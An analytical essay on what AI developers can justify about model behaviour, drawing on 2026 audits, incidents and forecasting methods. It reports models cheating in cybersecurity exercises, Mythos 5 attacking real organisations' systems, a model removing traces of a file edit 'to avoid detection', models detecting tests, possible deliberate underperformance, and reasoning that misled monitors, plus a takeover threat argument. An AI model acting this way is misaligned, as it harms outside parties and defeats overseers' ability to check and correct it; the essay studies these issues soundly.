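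The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it does not show how much AI helps now. But the programmers never saw the same task done both with and without AI, and neither do the staff of AI companies who estimate how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

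### What went into the system

A developer describing how it trained a system is mostly reporting from its own records, so access to the facts matters more than intuition. Anyone else with the records can check the account, but this is difficult because the records are enormous.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its logs for cybersecurity tests in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from reinforcement learning. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had selected, and Anthropic found no further case as serious. The company's first count was wrong even though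 it held all the evidence, and it discovered the error partly because METR, an outside organisation, had asked to see the files.

A developer can have full records of a model's training and still not know why it had the effect it did. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours carrying on with its task. It found examples in the training logs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. It did reduce the problem by adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour.

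### What the tests recorded

A developer can also state precisely what a system did in past tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted how often five models broke the rules of cybersecurity exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The highest rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, a sample size at which chance alone leaves a range of about 11 to 17 percent. AISI also treats its figures as minimums, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

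Asking the models was no substitute for watching them. They described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Rare behaviour is harder to measure. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

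### From 900 queries to 90,000

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, describe a way to learn more from a small test. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query it usually refuses might produce something harmful once in a million tries. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A developer can often calculate it without a million tries, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

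Jones and colleagues then look at how the probability for the worst query rises as the number of queries grows. Their formula is

−log p(n) = A/nᵏ,

where p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They fit the constants A and k to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. The formula has the same shape as the one that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy.

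Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 1-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold step, one query in 10,000 has a 1-in-100 chance, and one in 100,000 has a 1-in-10 chance. A test of 1,000 queries would very probably show no failures, but it would provide enough information to predict that someone among 100,000 users will find a query that produces the behaviour about one time in ten.

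The researchers tried this on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86 percent of cases. Forecasting the single worst query was harder. The average error across all settings, including tests of only 100 queries, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that extrapolates from average behaviour was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

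This is an unusually good safety forecast because it has a stated error and a developer can check its accuracy after release. But its scope is modest. Companies handle billions of queries a day, about 10,000 times as many as the largest sample in the experiment. The simulated users also did not learn from their failures, whereas a determined person would.

The method assumes that test queries resemble those in use and that the model treats both alike. In 2026, problems emerged with both assumptions.

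### Incidents that the audits did not predict

The four incidents in Anthropic's logs happened in exercises from the same outside supplier, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models entered the systems of real organisations.

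In June, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, to be about as well behaved as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models, though it noted that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user's sake. Anthropic later acknowledged that nothing in its pre-release audits had led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Afterwards it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing its own increased uncertainty.

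The company also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

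Another model, which Anthropic used only internally, stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. When the researchers re-ran the episode, the model usually continued the attack, so the original run alone would have made it seem more restrained than it was.

AISI had a separate incident in July, during exercises in which it had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) responded by tightening its security, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is a sensible response when forecasts of a model's behaviour are unreliable.

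Anthropic found misbehaviour in only a handful of runs among millions, all in exercises that told a model to attack something, with the usual safeguards switched off, so this doesn't show that Claude misbehaves often. The cases still matter for what developers can foresee, because Anthropic had every transcript and months of experience with its own models, yet misjudged how they would act and, at first, why they had acted that way.

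### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better in such tests. Their training may have improved, or they may have noticed they were in a test.

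Models now very often notice that they may be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases when AISI tested it. OpenAI has the same problem with its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

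If one model always behaves well and another behaves well only when it suspects a test, a developer can tell them apart only in tests they don't recognise. If both suspect a test 96 percent of the time, only 40 of 1,000 tests without a failure would show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect one. By the calculation above, 40 such results rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent, whereas 1,000 would rule out rates above 0.3 percent.

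This is close to a worst case, for two reasons. A model may consider that something might be a test without believing it is or changing its behaviour. The model may also be just as suspicious in ordinary use, in which case the tests still represent ordinary use fairly well. Any difference between the two settings makes the tests less representative, and the 96 percent figure does not measure that difference.

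A model's suspicion that a situation isn't real can make its behaviour worse. Mythos 5 attacked real targets while describing them as simulated, so a developer can't simply assume that a model will behave worse in real use than in tests, or dismiss bad results as play-acting. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

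In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a fair complaint about Anthropic's latest tests. The company reported how often Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of being tested, but gave hardly any estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The obvious experiment is to run the same task with and without the clues that reveal it is a test, and compare the results. Anthropic did a small version of this with its edited transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident.

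More realistic tests would help too, and Anthropic now builds some from records of real work inside the company. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's doubts about this remedy. Models may recognise tests more often than its instruments can detect, and a model might deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous abilities to face less monitoring. Tests also have to become more realistic as models get better at recognising them.

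### Looking inside

If a model's words and test behaviour are poor evidence, researchers can examine the numbers it computes internally as it works. They look for patterns associated with particular concepts, and some tools translate these patterns into ordinary language.

The method has found things that reading transcripts would have missed. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that gave itself permission to edit a file, removed the traces and called this tidying up. Patterns linked to concealment and strategic manipulation were active inside the model, and the translation tool produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic said such cases were extremely rare, and the final version seemed better behaved.

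The figures that cheema discusses also come from internal evidence. An investigator examines a transcript together with readings from inside the model, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. The method can count this awareness even if the model never mentions a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the awareness to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three recent predecessors.

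Reading a model's internal states is so far mostly a tool for diagnosis. In the incident with Mythos 5, internal readings gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Before release, similar analysis had indicated that the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out, yet Anthropic did not foresee how far it would go. A reading can show that a concept is active at a certain moment, but nobody has shown how to use such readings to estimate the probability that a model will do something in a new situation.

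A related weakness is that a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its past incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions in real time did catch it.

### Who checks the developer

Outsiders usually cannot check a developer's claims about what happens inside the company, so the credibility of those claims depends partly on who else has examined them. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough examination so far. METR estimated that the recent pace of improvement was about double the earlier pace.

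The public cannot examine most of what METR's staff saw. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR also had the right to disclose that its findings depended on the withheld information. It did so, and warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the withheld evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another group of experts might have reached a different figure.

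Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. Naam calls them irresponsible and points out that OpenAI and Google have published detailed figures on how well AI does their own research tasks. Both can be right, since the missing evidence may have revealed much more about method than success rates do. But readers can't tell how much of it would have helped a competitor.

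Reports on developers' internal models can be published without heavy redaction. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their best internal models, and METR stated that the report omitted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

METR has some claim to independence. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its May review shows that it is willing to disagree publicly with Anthropic. Its finding on acceleration is also somewhat more believable because, according to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

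Still, the company decides who can test its models. AISI had tested Mythos 5 and reported its worst behaviour, but Anthropic did not give AISI the next version before release, according to the headline of eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Whatever the reason, outside testing is a weaker check when the developer can decline it.

### A threshold met in advance

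Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November the company announced that it had met this threshold, in a filing for its planned share sale that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The policy applies if the company either observes or expects a certain acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the required speed-up from current models.

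When it released Mythos 5.2 one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that using the model internally did not double the pace of its research. The supporting estimate of overall progress was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits gave a value of 2 or more. Mowshowitz rightly objects that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling from those figures. The two statements are consistent only because one is about a current model and the other is a forecast.

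Acting on a forecast is reasonable here. Anthropic admits in the same filing that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened, so a safeguard triggered only by observation may start too late. However, outsiders cannot check a forecast as they could a measurement, and Anthropic did not give a date or probability against which to score it.

Developers' incentives also conflict. News of fast progress may attract investors, but crossing a safety threshold brings extra obligations and public alarm. The risk of lawsuits over false statements in a share filing discourages companies from making things up, but it also encourages them to list every risk they can think of. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's managers take rapid acceleration seriously, but they have no record of scored forecasts on how fast it will come.

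### Before and after

All of this evidence concerns systems that people can still switch off, retrain or withdraw. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this limits what we can learn from it about superintelligence.

1. Before an AI system is able to overpower its makers, they can correct it if it misbehaves, and it would gain little by resisting.
2. After it is able to, resistance could succeed, and the makers may get no second chance.
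3. Developers can collect evidence only before that point, but they need the system to behave well after it.
4. The two situations differ in exactly the respect that might change the system's behaviour.
5. So good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach after launch. The argument holds even if the system is not secretly waiting for its chance, because a system with no plan might find, once it becomes capable enough, that actions it never had reason to consider now serve its goals. Developers could avoid the problem by predicting the system's choices from its goals, but they do not know those goals well enough.

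The usual reply is that developers will reach superintelligence through successive generations of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so they can predict how the next one will behave, build it, check the prediction and correct their methods. Genewein and colleagues think the future may bring a series of large changes rather than a single step, which would allow many such rounds. Developers could then slowly acquire the feedback and the record of scored predictions that they now lack.

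Such claims already have a precedent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that the same argument would cover future models within a stated scope. A claim like this is useful because it can turn out to be wrong.

The incidents of 2026 provide evidence both for and against the gradual approach. Models misbehaved while they were still far too weak to overpower anybody, and the company noticed and changed its tests and training, which is how the approach is meant to work. But one incident went unnoticed from January to August, and part of the later improvement may have come from models suspecting that they were being tested. AISI also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Cheating seemed to depend on the details of training,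 so there is no trend from which to forecast how the next generation will behave, let alone a superintelligence.

Small steps can also hide a large change. Anthropic presents the risk from each new model as a difference from the previous one. Mowshowitz accepts that frequent releases make this almost unavoidable, but he fears that the company will rely on an old argument for too long by dismissing one marginal change after another. Even if every step is sound, confidence falls as the steps accumulate. If a developer is 95 percent sure that its methods will carry over from one generation to the next, and the steps are independent, it should be only about 60 percent sure that they will carry over through ten steps. Testing each generation would restore confidence, but a developer making a promise today about the tenth does not yet have those results.

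Assessments may also be too slow to keep up with AI progress. METR needed 11 weeks for its assessment. In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's model, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days once AI takes over the research. At that pace, software would double about seven times during one such assessment. AI could do some of the checking faster, provided people had good reason to trust it.

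The reply therefore supports careful claims about the next generation. It answers Yudkowsky and Soares only if developers can make the last step small, by creating realistic situations in which a weaker system could gain something by resisting and does not recognise that it is being tested. Developers cannot yet do this reliably, with suspicion at 96 percent. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument shows only that the earlier evidence is weak. They need further arguments about goals to conclude that the later behaviour will be bad.

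### Sentences a developer could defend

The left-hand column gives examples of statements that a developer could justify with the right records. The cheating figures are AISI's for GPT-5.4, and the other details are invented.

| Subject | Could justify | Could not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "We rewarded the model for passing these 3,000 programming tests, and an outside reviewer has seen the logs." | "We trained the model to be honest, so it is honest." |
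| Tests | "The model cheated in at least 67 of 475 runs." | "The model cheats 14 percent of the time." |
| Use | "Among 90,000 queries like the 900 we tested, we expect the worst to succeed about once in 100 tries, and we may be wrong by a factor of ten or more." | "The model will never give anyone dangerous instructions." |
| A successor | "Our safety argument covers the next model if it stays below these scores, and we will check before release." | "A superintelligence built with our methods will do what we want." |

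On present evidence, a developer could not justify claiming either that a superintelligent system would have goals of its own or that it would not. Anthropic found that its models had recklessly pursued the tasks they were given, and found no sign of goals beyond those tasks, but this does not show what a far more capable system would aim at. A developer could honestly say that it does not know, and name in advance the test results that would make it stop development.
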